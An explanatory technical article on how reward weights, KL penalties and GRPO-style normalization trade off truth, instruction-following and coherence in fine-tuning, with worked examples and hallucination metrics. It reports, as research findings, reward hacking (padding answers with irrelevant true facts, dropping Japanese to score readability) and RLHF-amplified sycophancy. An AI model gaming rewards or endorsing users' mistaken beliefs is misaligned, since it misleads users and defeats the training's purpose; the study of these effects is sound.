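# Weighting truth, instruction-following and coherence in fine-tuning and RLHF

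## What fine-tuning rewards, and how hallucination is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a language model, which at first only predicts text, into a system that answers questions and carries out instructions. Developers train it to give answers that are true, do what the user asked and read well. These goals mostly agree, but when they conflict, the result depends on how much weight each one carries in training. Developers may set these weights numerically, or the weights may be a by-product of the data. A poor balance can produce hallucination, where a model presents a statement as fact even though it is false or lacks support.

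Suppose a user asks what Marie Curie won her two Nobel Prizes for. A long answer says that she shared the 1903 physics prize for research on radioactivity and won the 1911 chemistry prize for discovering polonium and radium. It adds that she received the 1911 prize in Stockholm from King Oscar II, who had in fact died in 1907. The rest of the answer is true. A short answer correctly describes only the 1903 prize. A third answer is "I don't know."

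The long answer ranks last on truth alone, because the others contain nothing false. It ranks first on instruction-following, because the short answer covers only one of the two prizes and "I don't know" covers neither. The answers are about equal on coherence (readable, self-consistent text that follows logically and does not repeat itself), since the wrong king fits the sentence as well as the right one would. Tone also gives readers little help in spotting errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of models' wrong answers. Models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but hedges distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

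### The training steps

Before fine-tuning, a model is pretrained. It learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, shows the untuned Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues into gambling law and calendar trivia. The fine-tuned Tülu 3 405B names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

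Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces most of that change in format. Developers pair prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers token by token. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used about 10,000 examples. SFT has no explicit reward, so the choice of examples determines how much weight it gives to truth, instruction-following and coherence.

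Next, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A labeller who prefers the long Curie answer to the short one has in effect accepted one false detail in exchange for a more complete answer. A reward model then learns to predict such choices. It gives each answer a single score, r, and training fits the scores so that the probability of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is 2 higher.

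In the reinforcement-learning step, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually PPO or GRPO, makes the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so it favors only answers that score above the average. Training a reward model on human preferences and then using it for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The same algorithms can use rewards from other sources, such as an answer key in mathematics or an automatic fact-checker.

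Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that skips the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and s(y) is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer y. The loss falls as s(y) for the chosen answer rises relative to s(y) for the rejected one. Lambert points out that the loss depends only on the gap between these two values, and that in practice both answers' probabilities often drop, with the rejected answer's dropping further.

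Fine-tuning recipes have grown since InstructGPT, but they still rely on imitation, comparison and reward. Tülu 3 used roughly a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Several developers now train separate specialist models and distil them into one.

### The objective

Reinforcement learning with several goals maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, minus a charge for moving away from the starting point:

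$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

- x is a prompt from the training set D, and y is an answer.
- π is the model in training, which gives each answer a probability π(y | x).
- 𝔼 is an average, over prompts and over answers the model itself writes.
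- r_i is a reward term, the score for one quality such as factual accuracy, and w_i is its weight.
- π_ref is the reference model, usually the one that SFT produced.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the model's own answers, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree.
- β sets the size of the KL penalty. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference.

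Raising the weight on a reward term shifts probability toward answers that score well on that term, by an amount that also depends on β. Plain RLHF has only one reward term, so any balance between truth and completeness is implicit in the labellers' choices.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) give a well-formed answer a reward of F/(T+1) + λ log(1+F) + μW, where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that a fact-checker supports. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the reference model's and 0 if not. The accuracy term, F/(T+1), has weight 1, while λ and μ are the weights on detail and overall quality.

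### True to the world or true to the text

Whether an answer is accurate depends on what it is compared with. Factuality is how well a model's claims agree with the world, and faithfulness is how well its answer agrees with the text or instructions it was given.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which factuality and faithfulness conflict. A user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town and asks where, according to the document, they took place. A model that answers "Cape Town" follows the prompt and is faithful to the document, but it repeats a falsehood. The answer "Paris" is factual but unfaithful. On this prompt, a reward for factuality and a reward for faithfulness would push training in opposite directions.

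The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted between these standards. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, through summarization to its present loose use for any fluent falsehood. In the paper's example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address contradicts the passage but tells the truth. Liu and colleagues conclude that a hallucination rate means little unless whoever reports it names the reference and says which source takes precedence when two disagree. That seems right, and it applies to every rate in this field.

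Bang and colleagues prefer a narrower definition of hallucination, inconsistency with the training data or the input. Under this definition, a model trained up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games is out of date but not hallucinating. Most work on training uses the broader sense. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two standards under the term "grounding". A claim is grounded if it is supported by the supplied text or, where there is none, by reliable world knowledge.

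### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each one against a chosen source. Factual precision is the share of these facts that the source supports. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

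FActScore tested three systems on biographies of 183 people, with annotators checking each fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from the search-based Perplexity AI. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all facts matter equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

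*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the idea to answers that mix facts with advice, opinion or fiction. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and writes out only the claims that can be checked against evidence, replacing pronouns with names. Each claim becomes a Google query. A model then reads up to ten results and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

VeriScore's "unsupported" label covers both claims that search results contradict and claims they neither confirm nor contradict. When human annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found support for 176. The results contradicted only 9 of the other 144 and were inconclusive for the remaining 135. A hallucination rate from VeriScore therefore mainly reflects claims that a search could not settle, some of which are presumably true. The rate also depends on the checking model. Song and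 colleagues used GPT-4-era models, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs the same procedure with GPT-5, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Claim-level scoring is also slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that an average answer has 14 sentences and 23 claims, and takes about 60 model or search calls and 100 seconds to score. That is acceptable for a final test but too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every sampled answer. Chen and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds by running the calls in parallel.

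### What precision leaves out

A long answer with 8 of 10 claims supported has a precision of 80%, while a short answer with 2 of 2 supported has a precision of 100%, even though the long answer contains four times as many supported claims. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its FActScore by writing less or by abstaining more, since their average omits abstentions.

VeriScore adds a form of recall. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number needed for full recall. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers in each domain. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P+R).

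| Answer | Precision | Recall, K = 10 | F1@10 | F1@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 supported | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 of 2 supported | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| "I don't know" | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The long answer scores much higher than the short one at K = 10 but lower at K = 2, and the order flips at K = 2.5. Choosing K is therefore another way of setting a weight, even though it looks like a measurement detail.

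Recall of this kind counts supported claims whether or not they help answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early training run by Chen and colleagues replied that he is an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. This is reward hacking, gaining reward in a way that does not serve the goal the reward stands for. Measuring coverage, or how much of the information needed to answer a question appears in the response, requires a list of that information for each question. Wang and colleagues had language models write such a list for each prompt, with required and optional points. An answer earns up to 0.8 in proportion to the required points it covers, and optional points add the last 0.2 only if it covers every required point.

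Their grounding score is stricter than precision because a single unsupported sentence lowers an answer's score from 1 to 0. If the two unsupported claims in the long answer make even one sentence unsupported, that answer scores 0, while the short answer scores 1. The same text can therefore have a hallucination rate of 20% counted by claim and 100% counted by answer, so a rate is close to useless unless its unit is stated.

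Hallucination benchmarks should report abstentions separately from wrong answers. Bang and colleagues put short questions drawn from Wikipedia to 13 models and measured how often each model declined to answer, how often it was wrong when it did answer, and how often it was right out of all questions. Llama 3.1 405B declined 56.8% of the time, was wrong in 26.8% of the answers it gave, and was right on 31.6% of all questions. For GPT-4o the figures were 4.1%, 45.2% and 52.6%. Both models are old now, but the same calculation applies to newer ones. Out of all questions, Llama answered about 12% wrongly and GPT-4o about 43%, but GPT-4o also gave many more right answers. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A test that gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know" treats the two as equally bad, so guessing never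 lowers a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing in this way.

Win rate is how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a comparison model's. It catches faults that claim counts miss, such as irrelevance or unhelpfulness. A win rate of 50% against the model from before training means no change. Chen and colleagues use win rate as a guardrail but do not trust it for facts, because language-model judges hallucinate too. Measures of coherence are rougher. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used direct human ratings as well as perplexity, which measures how badly a separate language model predicts the text. The paper treats lower perplexity as higher coherence, but a smoothly worded falsehood can also have low perplexity.

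### Multiple-choice tests

Many fine-tuning papers measure truthfulness with *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which is much easier to run. It has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, for instance about what happens if you smash a mirror. In the original version, the model writes an answer, which counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also rate informativeness. The best GPT-3 setup gave true answers to 58% of questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%. For a human participant, the figures were 94% and 87%.

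In the multiple-choice version, the scorer computes the probability the model assigns to each of several prewritten answers and reports the share of probability on the true ones. A common variant, MC1, checks only whether the most probable answer is true. Neither score can detect invented details, because the model writes nothing, and neither measures abstention rate or coverage. A model's multiple-choice score can rise even as a larger share of the claims in its own writing are unsupported.

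The probabilities also depend on wording. Bang and colleagues reviewed the items that Llama 3.1 405B failed under MC1 and judged that the model could have been factually correct on more than 200 of them, about a quarter of the test. They suggest tone as one explanation, since the model can assign more probability to a false option phrased the way it usually writes than to a true option phrased differently. They also found reference answers that were disputable or outdated. One, on the legality of cannabis in Asia, was wrong for a time because Thailand had temporarily decriminalized the drug.

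## How changing a weight changes the answers

For each prompt, one distribution over answers maximizes the weighted rewards minus the KL penalty, and a short formula describes it. Training only approaches this optimum, but the formula still explains why some changes to a weight transform a model's answers, while others do nothing or backfire.

### The exponential reweighting formula

Fix a prompt and let R(y) = Σ w_i r_i(y) be the total weighted reward of answer y. The objective is then the average of R(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the model's own answers. Since R(y) equals β log e^{R(y)/β}, the reward and the penalty fit inside one logarithm:

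$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^{R(y)/β}, turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The whole expression then equals β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change Z, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π* are identical. The best possible model is therefore

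$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad R(y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y)$$

Each answer's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(weighted reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this result to argue that training with a KL penalty is better understood as matching a target distribution than as maximizing reward.

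Z cancels when we compare two answers, y and y′:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\; \exp\!\left(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\beta}\,\big[r_i(y) - r_i(y')\big]\right)$$

Only the ratios w_i/β matter, so doubling every weight and β together changes nothing. A one-point lead on a term multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 when w_i/β = 1 and by 20 when w_i/β = 3. If every candidate answer has the same score on a term, such as coherence, that term has no effect, however large its weight.

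### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model has only four possible answers to the Marie Curie question, and β = 1. Answer A is complete but includes the false detail about King Oscar, so its all-or-nothing truth score is zero. B is true but shorter, C is "I don't know", and D has the same content as B in garbled prose. The scores and weights below are in the order truth, instruction-following, coherence.

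| Answer | Scores | Reference | Weights (1, 2, 1) | Weights (3, 2, 1) | Weights (3, 0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete but false | 0, 1, 1 | 50% | 55.4% | 14.4% | 7.5% |
| B: true and shorter | 1, 0.6, 1 | 20% | 27.1% | 52.0% | 49.5% |
| C: "I don't know" | 1, 0, 1 | 10% | 4.1% | 7.8% | 18.3% |
| D: true but garbled | 1, 0.6, 0.3 | 20% | 13.4% | 25.8% | 24.6% |

With weights (1, 2, 1), A has a total reward of 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, and 0.5 × e³ is 10.0. The same calculation gives 4.9 for B, 0.7 for C and 2.4 for D. These add up to 18.1, so A's new probability is 10.0/18.1, or 55%. A is false, yet it has become more common even though truth has a positive weight.

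B gains on A, whose lead shrinks from 2.5:1 to about 2:1. But C loses heavily on instruction-following, and D loses on coherence. Both are true answers, and their losses outweigh B's gain, so the total share of true answers falls. The truth weight would have to be 1.22 just to keep the false answer at its original 50%.

Raising the truth weight to 3 cuts the false answer's share to 14% and makes B the most common answer. It also nearly doubles the share of D, the garbled answer, because D is true. The average coherence score drops from 0.91 to 0.82, although the weight on coherence stays the same.

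Lowering the instruction weight to 0.5 halves the probability of the false answer again, to 7.5%. Most of the freed probability goes to "I don't know", which rises to 18%, and B becomes slightly less common. A developer who tracked only the share of false answers would choose these weights and get a model that helps users less.

### The covariance rule

The effect of a small change in a weight follows from the same formula. Raising w_i slightly changes log π*(y) in proportion to (r_i(y) − 𝔼[r_i])/β. Answers that score above the model's average on term i become more likely, and answers below the average become less likely. The effect on the average score for any term j is therefore

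$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_j]}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r_i, r_j)$$

The covariance is positive if answers that score high on i also tend to score high on j, and negative if they tend to score low on j. It depends on the current model, so it changes during training.

When i and j are the same term, the covariance is a variance and cannot be negative, so under the ideal formula, raising a term's weight never lowers that term's average score. With weights (1, 2, 1), the variance of truth in the example is 0.247, so adding 0.1 to the truth weight raises the share of true answers by about 2.5 percentage points. The covariance of truth with instruction-following is −0.112, so the same change lowers the average instruction score by about 0.011.

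Raising the truth weight has less effect as the model's answers become alike. Raising it from 1 to 3 lowers the share of false answers by 41 points, but raising it from 3 to 5 lowers the share by only 12 more. By then nearly all the answers are true, so they barely differ in truthfulness.

Negative covariances can be large in practice. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B at the two extremes of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Rewarding only helpfulness raised its helpfulness score on one dataset from 2.3 before reinforcement learning to 9.5, but reduced the share of harmless answers from 69% to 39%. Rewarding only harmlessness made 99% of answers harmless, but lowered the helpfulness score to −7.2.

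The rule also covers behaviors that no reward term measures. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimization. In the present notation, their Theorem 1 gives the exact change in the average of any bounded measure g of an answer:

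$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{R/\beta}\right)$$

Their Theorem 2 covers weak optimization. If the covariance between g and the reward itself, averaged over prompts, is positive under the reference model, then g rises on average for every β above some threshold. For sycophancy, this means agreement becomes more common when answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct the user, as they do for a sizable minority of prompts under public reward models.

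Theorem 2 also explains what happens with the first set of weights in the example. Under the reference model, truth has a variance of 0.25, a covariance of −0.13 with instruction-following and a covariance of −0.07 with coherence. Its covariance with the total reward is therefore 1 × 0.25 + 2 × (−0.13) + 1 × (−0.07) = −0.08, so answers with a higher total reward tend to score lower on truth. Raising the truth weight from 1 to 3 changes this covariance to +0.42.

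Theorem 2 does not extend to strong optimization. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential in Theorem 1 magnifies the highest rewards. This happens in the example because weights (1, 2, 1) give B the highest total, 3.2 against 3.0 for A. With these weights, the false answer's share is 55% at β = 1 and 56% at β = 0.5, but 51% at β = 0.25 and 25% at β = 0.1. The effect of the weights therefore depends heavily on β, which should be reported with them.

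### What reweighting cannot add

A complete and true answer would score (1, 1, 1) and have the highest total under any positive weights. It does not appear in the example because the model never produces it, and multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. Even if the reference model gave that answer 0.1% of the time, weights of (3, 2, 1) would raise that only to about 0.6%.

Training is also limited in practice because the algorithm can reinforce only answers that the model samples. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 samples, while one with a probability of one in a million appears in about one group in 60,000. Reweighting can make a model give a correct answer or admit ignorance more often, but it cannot supply a fact that the model has no tendency to produce.

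The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards. If truth is the only reward, the three true answers keep their original ratio of 2 : 1 : 2. As the truth weight grows without limit, the probability of the false answer approaches zero, and the model gives B 40% of the time, "I don't know" 20% and the garbled answer 40%. Dymetman calls this limit the "filtered model", the original model with its invalid answers removed. He links it to a common finding about training with answer keys. Accuracy on a single attempt improves, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds often declines, sometimes to below its level before training. One would expect this if training mostly concentrates probability on solutions the model could already find.

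### Nominal and effective weight

A reward term's nominal weight is the number the developer multiplies it by. Its effective weight is how strongly it influences training, which also depends on how much the term's scores vary from answer to answer. If truth scores range from 0 to 1 and coherence scores only from 0.90 to 0.95, coherence will have almost no influence even when the two nominal weights are equal.

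Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked this out for GRPO. When the model samples very many answers to a prompt, the correlation between a weighted term and the training signal is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(i,j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the weighted term i, σ is that of the total, and Cov(i, j) is the covariance between two weighted terms. For unrelated terms, this reduces to σ_i/σ. Two unrelated rewards with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the signal, so training mostly ignores the first.

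In the Curie example with weights (1, 2, 1), the correlations under the reference model are 0.73 for instruction-following, 0.47 for coherence and −0.44 for truth. The effective weight on truth is therefore negative, even though its nominal weight is positive.

Ichihara and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They added a translation-accuracy score to a readability score that penalized difficult Japanese words. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score, and Llama-3.2-3B learned to stop using Japanese characters. Given a sentence about technology changing people's lives, it returned a simplified English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge model rated the trained model's output above the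 original model's only 36% of the time.

Spread can also vanish during training. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the share of overlong answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the length weight was 0.25.

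According to the paper, length was the easier goal, so the model pursued it whatever the weight. At full weight, only 2.1% of AIME answers were overlong under GRPO, so the variance was about 0.02, less than a tenth of the maximum for a pass-or-fail score. By the covariance rule, a small change to the weight should then have little effect. Changing the weight had more predictable effects once the model earned the length reward only for correct answers.

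### What GRPO does to a summed reward

GRPO scales each answer's update by its group-relative reward, called the advantage. With several reward terms, the usual method adds them up first and then normalizes the sum:

$$A(y) = \frac{R(y) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their overall scale. Multiplying all the weights by 10 therefore leaves every advantage unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter, and scaling them together doesn't change the effect of β. In the ideal formula, it would be equivalent to dividing β by 10.

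Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived where this procedure settles. For large groups, and ignoring GRPO's limit on the size of each update, a stable model satisfies

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \dfrac{R(y) - \bar{R}}{\beta\,\sigma}}$$

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the trained model. The multiplier is no longer an exponential, partly because GRPO's usual penalty has a different gradient from the ordinary KL penalty. The coefficient is effectively βσ instead of β, so the restraint weakens on prompts where rewards hardly differ.

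If two answers start out equally likely and β = 1, the exponential formula raises the better one from 50% to 50.25% when their rewards differ by 0.01, and to 99.995% when they differ by 10. GRPO's formula raises it to 85% in both cases, because it depends only on which answer scored higher. Vojnovic and Yun note that a popular software library used a default β of 0.04. At that value, GRPO's formula gives the better of two answers a probability above 99.8%, whatever nonzero probability it started with.

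The same weights therefore have different effects under different algorithms. In the Curie example with β = 1 and weights (1, 2, 1), the exponential formula gives the false answer a probability of 55%. With the same numbers, Vojnovic and Yun's equation gives the false answer about 39% and B about 53%.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards because this acts as an adaptive step size, taking larger steps when rewards vary little. But small differences in reward are often noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in a prompt's update that quadruples when the standard deviation of the rewards halves.

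Summing the rewards before normalizing them also discards information. Suppose a group has two answers, and each answer earns 1 point for being true and 1 point for following the instructions. Liu and colleagues point out that totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) both become advantages of (−0.71, 0.71). If one answer fails at both goals, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one goal or both.

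### Normalizing each term separately

Both MO-GRPO and GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, reverse the order. They normalize each reward term within the group and then add up the results:

$$A(y) = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{r_i(y) - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

MO-GRPO gives every term a weight of 1. GDPO allows different weights, then normalizes the sum again across the training batch so that advantages do not grow as developers add terms. With K unrelated terms and equal weights, each term's correlation with the signal is 1/√K, whatever its original spread.

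The results of separate normalization are mostly favorable. In the Japanese translation test, it kept Llama's accuracy score at 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's 69% of the time. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A simpler remedy, dropping the division by the standard deviation, gave 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct format.

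On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 55.4% of problems before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO. Normalizing the rewards separately reduced the accuracy lost to the length reward but did not eliminate the loss. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more generally that separate normalization still weights the rewards implicitly, which leaves conflicts between them unresolved.

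The method brings the effective weights closer to the nominal ones, which helps only if the nominal weights were right for normalized scores. The table shows the advantages in the Curie example for a large group of answers from the reference model, with weights (1, 2, 1).

| Answer | Total reward | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete but false | 3.0 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
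| B: true and shorter | 3.2 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| C: "I don't know" | 2.0 | −2.31 | −3.27 |
| D: true but garbled | 2.5 | −0.93 | −1.90 |

Under plain GRPO, B has the highest advantage. After separate normalization, the false answer overtakes it. Truth scores had the wider spread, which gave them extra influence under plain GRPO. Dividing by that spread removes the extra influence, so the double weight on instruction-following has its full effect. The truth weight would have to rise to about 1.3 for B to lead again. Developers who switch methods will probably need to choose their weights again.

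*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that summing the weighted rewards before normalizing always gives answers with equal totals equal advantages, and describes this as a loss of information. This is a defect only if the total doesn't reflect what the developer wants. If the developer deliberately chose the weights to set how much truth to trade for completeness, answers with equal totals should get equal credit. Normalizing each reward separately changes that tradeoff from prompt to prompt.

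Overlapping reward terms can also distort the balance. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's influence even after each is normalized separately. Suppose a developer gives equal nominal weights to one truth reward and two fluency rewards that always agree. Fluency then counts twice. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, each fluency reward has a correlation of 0.89 with the combined signal, while the truth reward has a correlation of 0.45. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the normalization for such correlations, but when combined with GDPO it rescales all the advantages in a batch by the same factor, which leaves the balance between terms unchanged.

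Practical experience with GDPO is also mixed. Verma (2026) lists it among the ideas that failed in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on one or a few graphics processors. That is one practitioner's account, but the arithmetic does point to a weakness in the method. Unless a term's scores are identical across a group, in which case it contributes nothing, separate normalization stretches even trivial differences to the same spread as every other term's. If answers differ in coherence by a hundredth of a point, that difference becomes as large as the difference between true and false. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) instead adjusts each term's weight during training according to how far the model has already mastered it.

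### Where real training departs from the formula

The exponential formula assumes that optimization runs to completion. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO and GRPO as approximations of mirror descent, in which each step improves the objective while staying close to the current model. If every step were exact, a model partway through training would match the optimum for a larger β.

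Stopping early would then have the same effect as shrinking all the weights. Results from partway through training could also mislead a developer. With weights (1, 2, 1) and a target of β = 0.1, the false answer's share would climb from 50% to about 56% before falling to 25%. If the run stopped near the peak, the reward would seem to encourage falsehood, even though a longer run with the same reward would lower the false answer's share.

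A network also cannot represent every possible distribution. Dymetman shows that this matters most when β is small, because the objective then gives much more weight to the share of valid answers than to keeping their original proportions. In his example with three valid answers, one candidate model is valid 93% of the time and nearly preserves those proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of the probability on a single answer. With a small enough β, the second model scores better under the objective. Lowering β to strengthen a truth reward may therefore produce a model that gives a narrow set of stock answers instead of the filtered model.

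The rewards are imperfect, and the formula optimizes whatever score the checker returns, so a missed error counts as truth. Suppose a fact-checker overlooks the wrong king in answer A and gives the answer a truth score of 0.9 instead of 0. With weights (1, 2, 1), A's share is then 75%, and tripling the truth weight lowers it only to 71%. With an accurate checker, the same change lowered it from 55% to 14%. When a higher truth weight brings little improvement, the truth scores may be inaccurate.

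The formula treats each prompt separately. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves it by solving a separate maximization for each one. In a real network, all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that makes the model more cautious about Marie Curie also changes its answers about other people. This sharing lets training on a limited set of prompts improve answers to new ones. It also means that a weight can affect answers to questions where its reward term gave every answer the same score, and the formula cannot predict how.

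## Keeping text coherent and close to the original model

If unreadable text earns a high reward, training will produce unreadable text. Developers guard against this by adding a coherence score to the reward or by relying on the KL penalty to keep the model close to the reference model, which already writes fluent text.

### A score for the answer or a charge per token

Scoring coherence explicitly requires a judge. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long factual answers and used a judge model to flag meaningless repetition or garbled text. Each flagged answer lost 0.2 points. The accuracy term was 1 if the source material supported every claim and 0 otherwise, and answers with little information lost up to a further 0.2. These weights put truth far above readability. A garbled but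 detailed answer with every claim supported scored 0.8, while a well-written, detailed answer with one unsupported claim scored 0.

The KL penalty can be computed without a judge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation for a learned reward. The reward model scores the answer once, at the end, but every token receives its own penalty of β[log π − log π_ref]. Suppose the model in training gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference model gives it 1%. With β = 0.05, the penalty for that token is 0.05 × ln 50, or about 0.2 points. A misspelling that the reference model would almost never produce receives a larger penalty, and a whole answer made of such tokens receives a very large one.

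An explicit score reflects only the faults its judge checks for, while the KL penalty discourages any departure from the reference model, whether it makes the text worse or better.

### Early summarizers

The best-known early evidence comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The KL penalty was meant to stop the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had seen in training. The main runs used a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05.

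The team also trained models with a range of other β values, using an earlier version of the reward model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

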